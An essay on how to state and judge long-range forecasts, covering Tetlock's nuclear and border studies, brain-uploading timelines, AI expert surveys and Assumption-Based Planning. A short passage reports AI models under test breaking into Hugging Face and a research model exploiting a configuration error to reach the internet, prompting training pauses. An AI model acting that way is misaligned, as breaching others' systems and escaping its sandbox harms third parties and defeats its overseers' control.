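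A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance within five years, and expects the hazard rate to stay constant, should give it 36% within ten years and 67% within 25. Simply adding the risks would give 40% and 100%. Tetlock and colleagues compared each person's longer forecasts with what their five-year forecast implied under both methods. The actual forecasts differed by an average of 8 percentage points from the compounded figures and 10 points from the added ones.

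So the forecasters came closer to compounding than to adding. But most of those who started at 10% or more raised their later forecasts less than a constant hazard rate would require, and the nuclear specialists came closest to the required increase. The researchers suspect that people stayed too close to their first number, though they mention that the risk may not have been constant. Some of the shortfall could also be reasonable, because someone unsure of the hazard rate should raise the forecast more slowly than the formula would, as the unsure forecaster's 47% for a century shows.

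In 1997 Tetlock also asked for the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

The specialists' figures for 10 and 100 years both imply a constant yearly risk of about 0.5%. The others' figures imply 1.4% a year over the first decade but 0.5% a year over the century. This second group may have paid too little attention to the length of the period. But these figures are averages, and a group's average will show the same pattern if some members believe the yearly rate is high and some believe it is low, even when every member compounds correctly.

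### How far to trust the study

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The samples were tiny, and the nuclear forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so someone who thought an event had a 3% chance had to say zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. The researchers had also deliberately chosen things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance of doing well, and the period turned out to be fairly calm.

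The specialists' scores also depend on the one course history happened to take. They gave Iran an average 52% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power within 25 years, and it didn't. If it had, their advantage would have grown slightly. If somebody had used a nuclear weapon before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than everyone else on that question, because they had thought it less likely. Tetlock and colleagues add that nobody can tell whether the true yearly risk of nuclear war in those years was 5% or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, there was a 28% chance of going 25 years without one.

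A curve fitted to the scores and extended beyond 25 years suggests that, soon after year 50, forecasters would do no better on the border questions than someone who always said 50%. That estimate rests on three horizons in one period of history, so it is a guess about 50 years and almost no evidence about 300. Still, the study is good evidence against the view that nobody can foresee anything in politics beyond five years. The forecasters did best on questions where a few known conditions controlled the outcome.

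### Programmes that politics stopped or hurried

Nuclear weapons have spread much less than was technically feasible. In 1963 President Kennedy expected perhaps 25 or more nuclear powers, according to the follow-up by Tetlock and colleagues. Sixty years later there were nine. Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had the industry to build a bomb and didn't, while Sweden, Brazil, Argentina and South Africa abandoned weapons programmes. India exploded a device in 1974 but didn't test again until 1998, and Pakistan followed the same year. A forecast of the number of nuclear powers based only on who could build a bomb would have been far too high, even though the forecast that *somebody* would build one had come true in 1945.

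In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas, as its cost rose. The government had already spent about $2 billion and dug more than a quarter of the tunnel. Physicists wanted the accelerator partly to look for a particle called the Higgs boson. In 2012 the European laboratory CERN announced that it had found the particle with a less powerful machine. The political decision to cancel the American project therefore only delayed the discovery, because physicists could make it with a different accelerator.

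Politics can also make a change happen sooner. In May 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. At the time, the United States had put one man in space, for fifteen minutes. NASA landed two men on the Moon eight years later, largely because the government wanted to beat the Soviet Union and paid whatever that took. Once it had won, support fell. NASA cancelled three later landings, and after December 1972 nobody walked on the Moon for at least half a century. Extrapolating from either the budget of 1960 or the progress of the 1960s would have produced a wrong forecast, the first by missing the landing and the second by predicting a Moon base by 1990.

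These examples suggest that politics affects how many people use a technology, and when, more than whether anyone ever achieves it. But the sample is biased toward technologies that worked, such as the Moon landing and the bomb, because few people would remember a technology that politics stopped early enough.

### Success attracts money and opponents

The political risk we can observe today reflects the fact that mind uploading doesn't work yet. Nobody campaigns against it in 2026, because nobody can do it. A convincing emulation of a mouse would attract investors and governments that now ignore the field, but it would also alarm people who think copying a mind is wicked or who expect copies to take their jobs.

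Suppose the yearly risk of a lasting worldwide ban on uploading is 0.1% for ninety years, while uploading looks like science fiction, and 5% for the ten years before the first upload. The chance of a ban during the century is then 45%. A forecaster who applied the early yearly risk to the whole century would have said 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for such a rise in risk by giving regulation and war large roles in their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2043.

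The money that success attracts may matter more than the opposition it provokes. A rich sponsor who joins with ten years of work left could cut that to five, which would lower the cumulative risk, at 5% a year, from 40% to 23%. Whether success helps or hurts overall depends on whether supporters or opponents organise faster. In 2026, supporters and opponents of artificial intelligence were competing in this way.

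### Artificial intelligence in 2026

In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI then suspended some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to the Russian magazine Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models it watches. Safety measures like these can slow progress even when no one announces a pause.

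In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*). Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests. By late November it had released a later version, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter (*AI #196*, 2026).

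Anthropic, a rival developer, postponed the main training of its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that no safety incident caused the delay and that only a law could make every company comply. Anthropic is asking for legal limits on building more powerful models, and Amodei wants regulators to be able to block the release of dangerous ones. Eleven days before he published these views, the company had raised $81.3 billion to build such models, in the largest share sale in history.

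Two days after Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for an AI slowdown in September, US President Donald Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Trump sees AI mainly as a competition with China, and Congress is too divided to pass much regulation unless there is a major incident.

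Texas had already taken the opposite course. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that on 3 August the governor stopped new data centres from connecting to the state's grid until regulators had audited their use of power and water. Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centres. Jacobs notes in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that the order exempted projects with their own power supply.

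In September Abbott also stopped environmental permits for data centres. That pause ended in mid-November, but The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that the pause on grid connections had ended. By then Abbott had lost his bid for re-election. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, the winner, Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January, had promised to keep approvals paused until the state passed new laws. Nobody could have predicted from chip prices that a governor who had once welcomed the industry would turn against it in public, or that voters would replace him with someone who promised to go further.

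These months matter for a forecast about 2028 but hardly matter for one about 2100, since the companies' pauses lasted weeks and data centres can move to another state or country. A halt in the United States alone would also leave other developers working. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories about six or seven months behind. It estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work, so an American halt would slow them too. On those figures, the halt would delay the most advanced AI by well over six months but wouldn't stop its development.

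The pauses came close together, after models could break into other companies' computers. This timing fits the idea that the hazard rate rises as a technology approaches its goal. But the pauses are weak evidence about a permanent stop, because no government or company had tried to impose one.

### Forecasts that assume nobody interferes

The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts of AI development that are conditional on progress being as fast as is technically feasible. This division of work is sensible, because people who understand AI may know little about Congress or the Texas electorate. But the condition excludes slowdowns caused by voluntary pauses, regulation, local opposition to data centres, war, or investors losing patience. Interpreted strictly, the condition was already not being met by August 2026.

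To turn such a conditional forecast into a plain one, a reader needs two more numbers:

P(by t) = P(no slowdown) × P(by t, if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(by t, if slowdown).

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2032 if nobody slows the work down and 20% if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown has a 40% chance. The overall forecast is therefore 38%. A reader who takes the 50% as the whole forecast will think 2032 is the forecaster's median date, although the forecaster thinks AGI will probably come later. The gap between the two figures is likely to be widest for early dates, partly because there is less time to make up a delay and partly because rapid progress makes people want to slow down.

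Forecasts of uploading often depend on the same unstated condition. Sandberg's simulation, which included no wars or bans, gave a 40% chance of a brain emulation by 2064. Adding a 0.5% yearly risk of a permanent stop from 2026 onwards would lower that to about 34%. Delaying everything by eleven years instead would lower the 40% to 20%, because half of the runs that succeed by 2064 succeed after 2053. For 2300, the simulation gave an 80% chance. The same yearly risk of a permanent stop would lower that to roughly 65%, while the delay would make almost no difference.

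## Stating a dated forecast so that it can be judged

Readers can't adjust a forecast for wars and bans unless they know whether the forecaster already did. Forecasters seldom say whether they did, and many also leave out how confident they are or use words that could describe several different events. Such a forecast can sound clear at first but be impossible to judge right or wrong when the date arrives.

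### What old forecasts can teach

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, tried to find out how accurate people have been when forecasting at least ten years ahead. He looked at existing studies and paid for a new one, but concluded that it was hard to learn much from any of them.

Vague wording is one reason some forecasts are hard to judge. One forecast from 1964 was that people would be using a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that this came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. Another forecast from the same year was for "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases in 2000, which could mean one vaccine against everything or several ordinary vaccines that reach most people. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380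 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is much easier to judge, because anyone can compare it with a measurement.

But precise wording helps only if somebody keeps the right records. In 1967 a forecaster predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 or over by 2000. The researchers who checked this found two sources with substantially different figures, one of which covered only people aged 15 or over.

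Most forecasters also gave no probabilities. If half of someone's forecasts come true, that is a good result if they were 50% confident in each and a terrible one if they were 90% confident. Words like "likely" don't solve this, because people use them for very different probabilities. A grader also needs a baseline, such as a poll of educated people from the same year, to tell how difficult the forecasts were. And forecasters had little reason to be careful, since Muehlhauser found no sign that anyone connected with the best-known studies had gone back to check the results. Tetlock's forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders are valuable largely because he avoided most of these problems.

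The new study that Muehlhauser paid for also had a problem, because its researchers treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year. Under that rule, a forecast that people would be using a device in 2000 can count as a bad miss if they had been using it since 1980.

### A hundred innovations by 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright graded the list in 2002, and *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) examined his results.

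Albright asked eight people with scientific backgrounds to rate each forecast independently. A rating of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 one that might still come true, 4 one that was wrong, and 5 one that made the judge wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

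Three of the four best-rated forecasts were about computers and communications: cheap high-capacity communication, computers throughout business, and direct broadcasts from satellites to homes. The four worst were cheap missile defence, nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining, and human hibernation, which Kahn and Wiener had listed twice, once for hours or days and once for months or years. Hibernation therefore counted as two misses, so a hit rate depends partly on how forecasters divide up their list.

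The 45% is rough for other reasons too. If five judges gave a forecast 2 and three gave it 4, it failed with an average of 2.75, although most of the panel thought it had come true. The judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they accepted, and they agreed least about vague ones, such as the forecast of new techniques for keeping fit. Nobody had polled experts in 1967, so we can't tell how many of the hits were obvious at the time.

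Kahn and Wiener left it unclear how confident they were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, which might mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true, or only that they thought that many were likely. Muehlhauser inferred their confidence from a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have given everything on the first list more than 83%. On that reading they were badly overconfident. They could still have objected that they also wrote in the book that it was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

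### Same event, different date

Researchers can test how much a question's wording matters by asking about the same thing in several ways. In late 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which they called full automation of labour. They told both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

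The combined answers gave an even chance of machines doing every task by 2047, and an even chance of machines doing every occupation by 2116. The 69-year gap is strange. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and the second date shouldn't be later than the first.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differed, but they mention several differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, people had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Some people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have estimated when AI would be adopted,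 despite the instructions.

The assumption about disruption probably explains only a small part of the gap. Even if a disruption would stop all progress, it would need a 60% chance of happening within 24 years to cut a 50% chance by 2047 to 20%, and few AI researchers can have thought disruption was that likely.

The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half the researchers gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The other half gave the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both forms describe the same curve, F(t). Yet researchers who gave probabilities put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 34 years away, compared with 17 years for those who gave years. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally.

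That 17-year difference is larger than their best-known result, which is that the date for every task had moved 13 years earlier since their 2022 survey. The shift doesn't look like an effect of wording, however, because even the 34 years is less than the 37 they had found in 2022 by combining both forms. Changes between surveys that use the same questions are more trustworthy than the dates themselves. (The survey in which neuroscientists gave 2125 for a human brain emulation asked only for years. If the effect is the same there, asking for probabilities would have produced an even later date.)

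Grace and colleagues also assumed that the event would eventually happen. They fitted each person's three answers with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve that always rises to 100% eventually. Someone who thinks the event may well be impossible might answer 5% after 10 years, 8% after 20 and 10% after 50, but the fitted curve would still rise to 100%. The date of 2116 is 93 years after the survey, while the people who gave probabilities were usually asked about no more than 50 years ahead. For that half of the sample, the date depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

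In the survey's newer round, published in September 2026, the forecast date for an even chance moved to 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. This narrows the gap to 56 years but doesn't explain it. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, invited 19,874 researchers and used the answers of 1,580. It suspects that staff at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The researchers had answered in December 2024, so their forecasts were already 21 months old when published and took no account of the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Readers need to know when a forecast was made as well as when it was published.

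### How a condition gets lost

Sandberg's simulation gave a 50% chance of brain emulation before 2064 *if it ever arrives*. Sarma and colleagues omit this condition in the appendix to their RAND report, where they cite Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) as estimating an approximately 50% probability by 2064. A reader would naturally take that as the unconditional probability, which was only 40% in Sandberg's runs.

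The work cited also seems to be the wrong one. Sandberg got 2064 from a simulation he published in 2014, and the first versions of that paper used the Nordhaus data on computing, which give 2059. The cited roadmap, from 2008, is unlikely to have reached 2064 by another method. The appendix's references don't include the 2014 paper.

Sarma and colleagues explain that language models wrote most of their text, that the drafts sometimes cited the wrong version of a paper, and that every coauthor then checked every reference, but they missed this error. People also drop conditions when no language model is involved, because "50% by 2064" is shorter and more interesting than the full sentence.

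A second slip in the same report may do more harm. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although Grace and colleagues had told people to ignore adoption. That change makes the 69-year gap look like expert evidence that society will take decades to put capable machines to work, rather than a puzzle about wording.

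The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters called LEAP, had to correct a similar mistake about its own results. It had asked panelists what share of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. *Introducing LEAP* first presented the answers as probabilities of each kind of progress, and the institute revised the text after readers objected. The expected share of the panel choosing an outcome can be very different from the probability of that outcome. If somebody expects 30% of the panel to choose rapid progress, the chance that most of the panel will choose it could be anything from zero to nearly 60%.

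### What the 2026 panel forecast

LEAP's later question about AGI made the condition explicit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panelists' two-part answers from April and May. They first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. They then forecast the year this would happen, assuming that it would. The median expert gave an 80% probability that it would happen. On the assumption that it would, the medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

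The claim that experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050 leaves out the first part of the forecast. Multiplying each figure by 80% gives a rough overall forecast.

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance is therefore about 40% by 2050, and it reaches one half in the late 2050s.

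I say "roughly" because these are medians of separate answers, and multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the products. Suppose one expert gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 90% chance of arriving by 2050. A second expert answers 80% and 10%, and a third answers 30% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' individual forecasts for AGI by 2050 are 86%, 8% and 15%, with a median of 15%. The institute could avoid this problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

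The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system still counts if it costs up to five times as much to run as human labour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders required cheap robots and human-level costs, so their 0.4% by 2043 conflicts less sharply with this panel's forecast than it appears to. The remaining 20% includes the possibilities that AGI arrives after 2100, that it never arrives, and that it arrives but most panelists refuse to recognise it. LEAP is a three-year project, so it isn't clear who would be on the panel in 2050.

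### What a statement needs

The hardest part of stating a forecast is usually naming an event that people will recognise when it happens. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news article, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. Even in this small sample, researchers looking at the same systems would disagree about whether a forecast of "AGI by 2026" had come true.

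When no measurement fits the event, a forecaster can name judges. Muehlhauser cites a Metaculus question about whether a disputed low-energy nuclear technology would be shown to work by the end of 2018. Two named people would decide whether the evidence was "fairly convincing", and three named physicists would vote if the two disagreed. People who answered the question therefore had to predict how the judges would decide as well as whether the technology worked. For a forecast that covers centuries, the forecaster has to name an office rather than individuals, and should state what happens if that office disappears.

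A forecaster should give probabilities for several dates, including at least one that most readers will live to see, and a probability that the event will never happen. That last probability is useful even though nobody can ever confirm it, because it determines how much less confident the forecaster should become that the event will happen as the dates pass without it.

A forecaster should define the conditions of a forecast as carefully as the event. "No major disruption to science" is too vague, because a forecaster whose date passed without the event could point to a pandemic, or to the AI companies' pauses of 2026, and claim that the condition had failed. The forecaster should give each condition its own test and probability, and put an unconditional forecast next to the conditional one.

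A forecast should also report a model's output separately from what the forecaster believes. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when an AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Their original model extended a trend in the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete. They write that this method has "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to the event, or whether any length does. They have since added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Forecasters who see such weaknesses in their own model can hardly adopt its dates unchanged, so readers need both the model's dates and the forecasters' own, with reasons for the difference.

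Kahn and Wiener warned that a "surprise-free projection", which continues current trends, could be more probable than each of 999 alternatives and still have a probability well below 1%.

### "Uploading within three centuries", rewritten

Here is one way to state the claim in full. All the numbers are illustrative, and a forecaster would have to defend each one.

- *Date of the forecast:* December 2026.
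- *Event:* A computer model made from a scan of one person's brain passes a memory test. Before the scan, the person writes sealed answers to 200 questions about private memories, and a year later answers the same questions again. The model must get at least 80% as many right as the person did the second time. An AI system trained on everything the person left in writing or on video must get fewer than half as many.
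- *Judges:* Five scientists whom national academies of science, or their successors, appoint for the purpose. They also have to confirm that the answers came from a running model of the brain, and not from a program that searched the scan for memories. If no such body exists on a given date, the event counts as not having happened.
- *Conditions:* None. The overall forecast includes the risk of wars, bans and extinction.
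- *Chance that it ever happens:* 60%. This combines a 75% chance that the scientific premises are true, a 95% chance that computers become powerful enough and somebody pays for the work, and an 85% chance that nothing permanently stops it first.

| By the end of | If it ever happens | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 2% | 1% |
| 2064 | 10% | 6% |
| 2100 | 30% | 18% |
| 2150 | 55% | 33% |
| 2226 | 75% | 45% |
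| 2326 | 85% | 51% |
| Later than 2326 | 15% | 9% |
| Never | – | 40% |

On these numbers, a forecast that people will upload their minds within three centuries is only slightly more likely than not to come true. The median date is about 2140, assuming uploading ever happens. Without that assumption, the probability doesn't reach one half until about 2310.

A reader who disagrees with one number can replace it. For example, if the 75% for the premises is replaced with 40%, the neuroscientists' median for emulating an animal from its preserved brain, the chance of uploading by 2326 falls from 51% to 27%. A reader who wants to leave politics out can divide the 51% by 85%, which gives a 60% chance by 2326 if nothing permanently stops the work.

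The forecaster should also report that Sandberg's simulation gives 40% by 2064, and that a 75% chance that the premises hold would lower this to 30%. The forecaster might defend the table's lower figure of 6% by pointing to the cost of scanning, which the simulation leaves out, and to the neuroscientists' later dates. A reader who finds those reasons weak can raise the estimate towards 30%.

The table also commits the forecaster to how the probabilities should change later. If 2150 passes without an upload, the 33% in that row is redistributed among the other possibilities in proportion to their original probabilities. The chance of "never" rises from 40% to 60%, and the chance of an upload by 2326 falls from 51% to 27%. New evidence could justify different numbers in 2150, but the forecaster would have to say what that evidence was.

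Sceptics can state their forecasts in the same form. Suppose one gives uploading only a 10% chance by 2326 and spreads it over the years in the same proportions as the table. The sceptic's chance of uploading by 2100 is then 3.5%, compared with 18% in the table. Someone who trusted the two forecasters equally in 2026 and saw no upload by 2100 should trust the sceptic by only 54% to 46%, so 74 years without an upload would be only weak evidence for the sceptic.

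## Testing the assumptions before the date arrives

Waiting for the date is a slow way to learn who is right about uploading, since even 74 years without an upload would be only weak evidence for a sceptic's view over an optimist's. The assumptions behind the date can hold or fail much sooner. One established procedure for finding which assumptions to watch comes from military planners, who had to act on their view of the future as well as describe it.

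### Assumption-Based Planning

The US Army used to plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends into a likely future. Researchers at RAND thought this worked badly when no single future was very likely. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes their alternative, which starts from an existing plan and has five steps.

1. List the assumptions, meaning the assertions about the future on which the plan depends. Many will be unstated.
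2. Find the load-bearing ones, whose failure would change the plan substantially, and mark those that some plausible event could overturn within the period of the plan.
3. Name signposts, which are events or thresholds that would clearly show that a marked assumption was becoming weaker or stronger.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to turn out as the planner wants.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

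Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, applies the steps to a first date on a restaurant patio. Good weather is a vulnerable assumption, and a forecast of rain that morning is a signpost. Booking a table is a shaping action. Asking a neighbour today whether you could borrow a car on Friday is a hedge in case yours breaks down. The most dangerous assumption may be one the planner never wrote down, such as that the other person likes seafood.

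Here is what the steps might produce for a forecast of uploading.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scan holds enough information | Models built from maps alone predict recordings from a fly | Pay for maps and recordings of the same animals | Record people's brain activity while they are alive |
| Somebody pays for the work | A funder commits to a complete mouse map | Make mapping cheaper | Preserve brains until money appears |
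| No lasting worldwide ban | Several large countries ban research on emulation | Agree on rules before the first scandal | Keep laboratories in more than one country |

Someone who only wants an accurate forecast can stop after the signposts. A forecaster who takes a shaping action has to change the forecast too, because the action is meant to change the odds.

Governments could use signposts for AI in the same way. Sarma and colleagues want planners to decide in advance which observations would make them revise their assumptions. Their examples are AI systems that complete several-week software projects on their own or do more than half of AI research. Either would count against the assumption that AGI is far away.

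The evidence that the method works is thin. Dewar describes a manufacturing company that, in late 2000, was planning on the assumption that the economy would keep booming. The head of planning hadn't noticed the assumption, and the market fell before the company had fully considered a downturn. In 1987 the method revealed an unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The Army changed its doctrine to address the assumption, but the lead lasted. These cases suggest that planners overlook important assumptions and that outsiders can find them, but not that the organisations did better as a result. Dewar and colleagues admit that following one plan over time can't prove the method's worth unless there is a competing plan to compare it with.

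### Which number moves the answer

Planners usually find the load-bearing assumptions by discussion. When a forecast has numbers, a forecaster can also use sensitivity analysis, which means changing an assumption and recalculating the result. The illustrative forecast of uploading gave a 51% chance by 2326, which was the product of four numbers. This table shows how the chance changes when each number is varied alone and when all four are varied together. The ranges, like the forecast, are invented.

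| Assumption | Original value | Range tried | Chance of an upload by 2326 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scientific premises are true | 75% | 40–90% | 27–62% |
| Computers are powerful enough and somebody pays | 95% | 80–99% | 43–54% |
| Nothing permanently stops the work | 85% | 60–95% | 36–58% |
| It arrives by 2326, if it ever does | 85% | 60–95% | 36–58% |
| All four | | Lowest to highest | 12–80% |

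The premises matter most in the forecast for 2326, but timing matters more for 2064. The same forecast gave a 10% chance that uploading arrives by 2064 if it ever does, while Sandberg's simulation gave 50%. Varying that figure from 2% to 50% raises the overall chance of uploading by 2064 from 1% to 30%, whereas raising the probability of the premises from 40% to 90% raises it only from 3% to 7%. Forecasters should therefore focus on timing when the date is near, and on whether uploading is possible at all when it is distant.

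The result of testing a forecast's assumptions depends on the range tried for each one as well as on the formula. An assumption seems to matter little if the forecaster tries only a narrow range for it, and people tend to choose narrow ranges for things they feel sure about.

Changing one number at a time can also hide an assumption that matters. Suppose an event has two independent routes, each with a 90% chance of working, so the event has a 99% chance of happening. Removing either route lowers that chance only to 90%, so neither seems critical, but removing both lowers it to zero. If both routes need the same microscope, the forecast depends on that microscope, and the forecaster will find this only by changing both routes together.

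### Supposing that the forecast has failed

Sensitivity analysis can test only the assumptions that somebody has written down. In a premortem, people suppose that a plan or forecast has already failed and explain why. This can reveal unwritten assumptions, because they have to account for a failure instead of judging whether one is likely.

The hedging step of Assumption-Based Planning is almost the same exercise. Dewar and colleagues tell planners to treat the failure of an assumption as certain, even though it is only plausible. They recommend inventing a believable world in which the assumption has failed, then working out what people there would wish they had done.

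Suppose it is 2327 and nobody has ever been uploaded. Perhaps researchers emulated mice in the 2080s, but no human volunteer's memories survived preservation. Or medicine may have kept people healthy for so long that few wanted to be scanned, a possibility missing from the table above. A sceptic should instead suppose that somebody was uploaded in 2090. The explanation might be an instrument nobody had thought of in 2026, or an AI system that learned to fill in what the scans left out.

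A premortem helps find possibilities but is a poor way to estimate how likely they are, because it produces detailed causal stories like those that raised the estimates in the Istanbul experiment. Someone who imagines six vivid failures in a premortem should add any that were not already on the list, then estimate the probability of each as dispassionately as before.

### A worm as a signpost

A signpost is most useful when the forecaster says in advance how much it would change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to a human emulation by 2150 and chooses a validated emulation of the worm *C. elegans* by 2035 as a signpost. The forecaster thinks the worm emulation has a 60% chance of succeeding by then if the human forecast is true, and a 20% chance if it is false.

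In a hypothetical set of 100 equally likely futures, 50 contain a human emulation by 2150. The worm emulation succeeds in 30 of those 50 and in 10 of the other 50. If it succeeds, 40 futures remain possible and 30 of them contain a human emulation, so the forecast rises from 50% to 75%. If it fails, 60 remain possible and 20 of them contain one, so the forecast falls to 33%.

The general rule is

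odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the observation if the forecast is true / chance if it is false).

Success multiplies the odds by three (60/20), and failure halves them (40/80). Someone who started from the 33% in the illustrative forecast would move to 60% after a success or 20% after a failure.

The arithmetic is easy, but the 60% and the 20% are hard to justify. Nobody has a record of worlds in which people did or didn't emulate a human brain, so both figures are judgements. Here is where someone who started at even odds would end up with other figures.

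| Worm succeeds, if the human forecast is true | If it is false | Forecast after success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

After a success, only the ratio of the two figures matters, so the first and third rows agree. After a failure, their size also matters, because the absence of a worm by 2035 is weak evidence about 2150 if hardly anyone expected one.

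Two checks can catch careless inputs. The first is to compare them with expert estimates. The original figures imply a 40% chance of a worm emulation by 2035, which seems high because the median neuroscientist in the 2024 survey gave even odds only by 2045. The second is to confirm that the forecasts after success and failure, weighted by how likely each result is, average to the original 50%. If both are above 50%, the original forecast is too low.

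A failure would also be hard to interpret. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. A worm emulation could therefore remain unfinished in 2035 because the field was small, even if its methods were sound. Since the worm emulation might well fail even if the human forecast is true, there is reason to treat a failure as weaker evidence against that forecast. Success could be ambiguous too. Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" by the properties a model needs to count as an emulation at all, but meeting that definition doesn't show that the model is accurate, and the field still has no agreed test of accuracy.

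Paying for a worm emulation would test the forecast and could also help make it come true, because Zanichelli and colleagues expect validated emulations of small animals to help justify spending on mammals.

Several signposts can share a cause, so it is easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose an emulated fruit fly, like an emulated worm, would triple the odds on its own. If both emulations succeed, tripling even odds twice gives 90%. But once somebody has emulated a worm, a fly emulation may be likely whether or not the human forecast is true, say 80% if it is true and 60% if it is false. The fly then multiplies the odds by only four thirds, which raises the forecast from 75% to 80%.

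### Finding the questions worth asking

The worm was a signpost chosen by guesswork, and a better one might exist. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find questions that serve as signposts systematically. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as AI reducing the population below 5,000.

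Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Each gave a probability of extinction, then named events that would change that probability a great deal and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions, which form a tree because an event could depend on an earlier one. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen.

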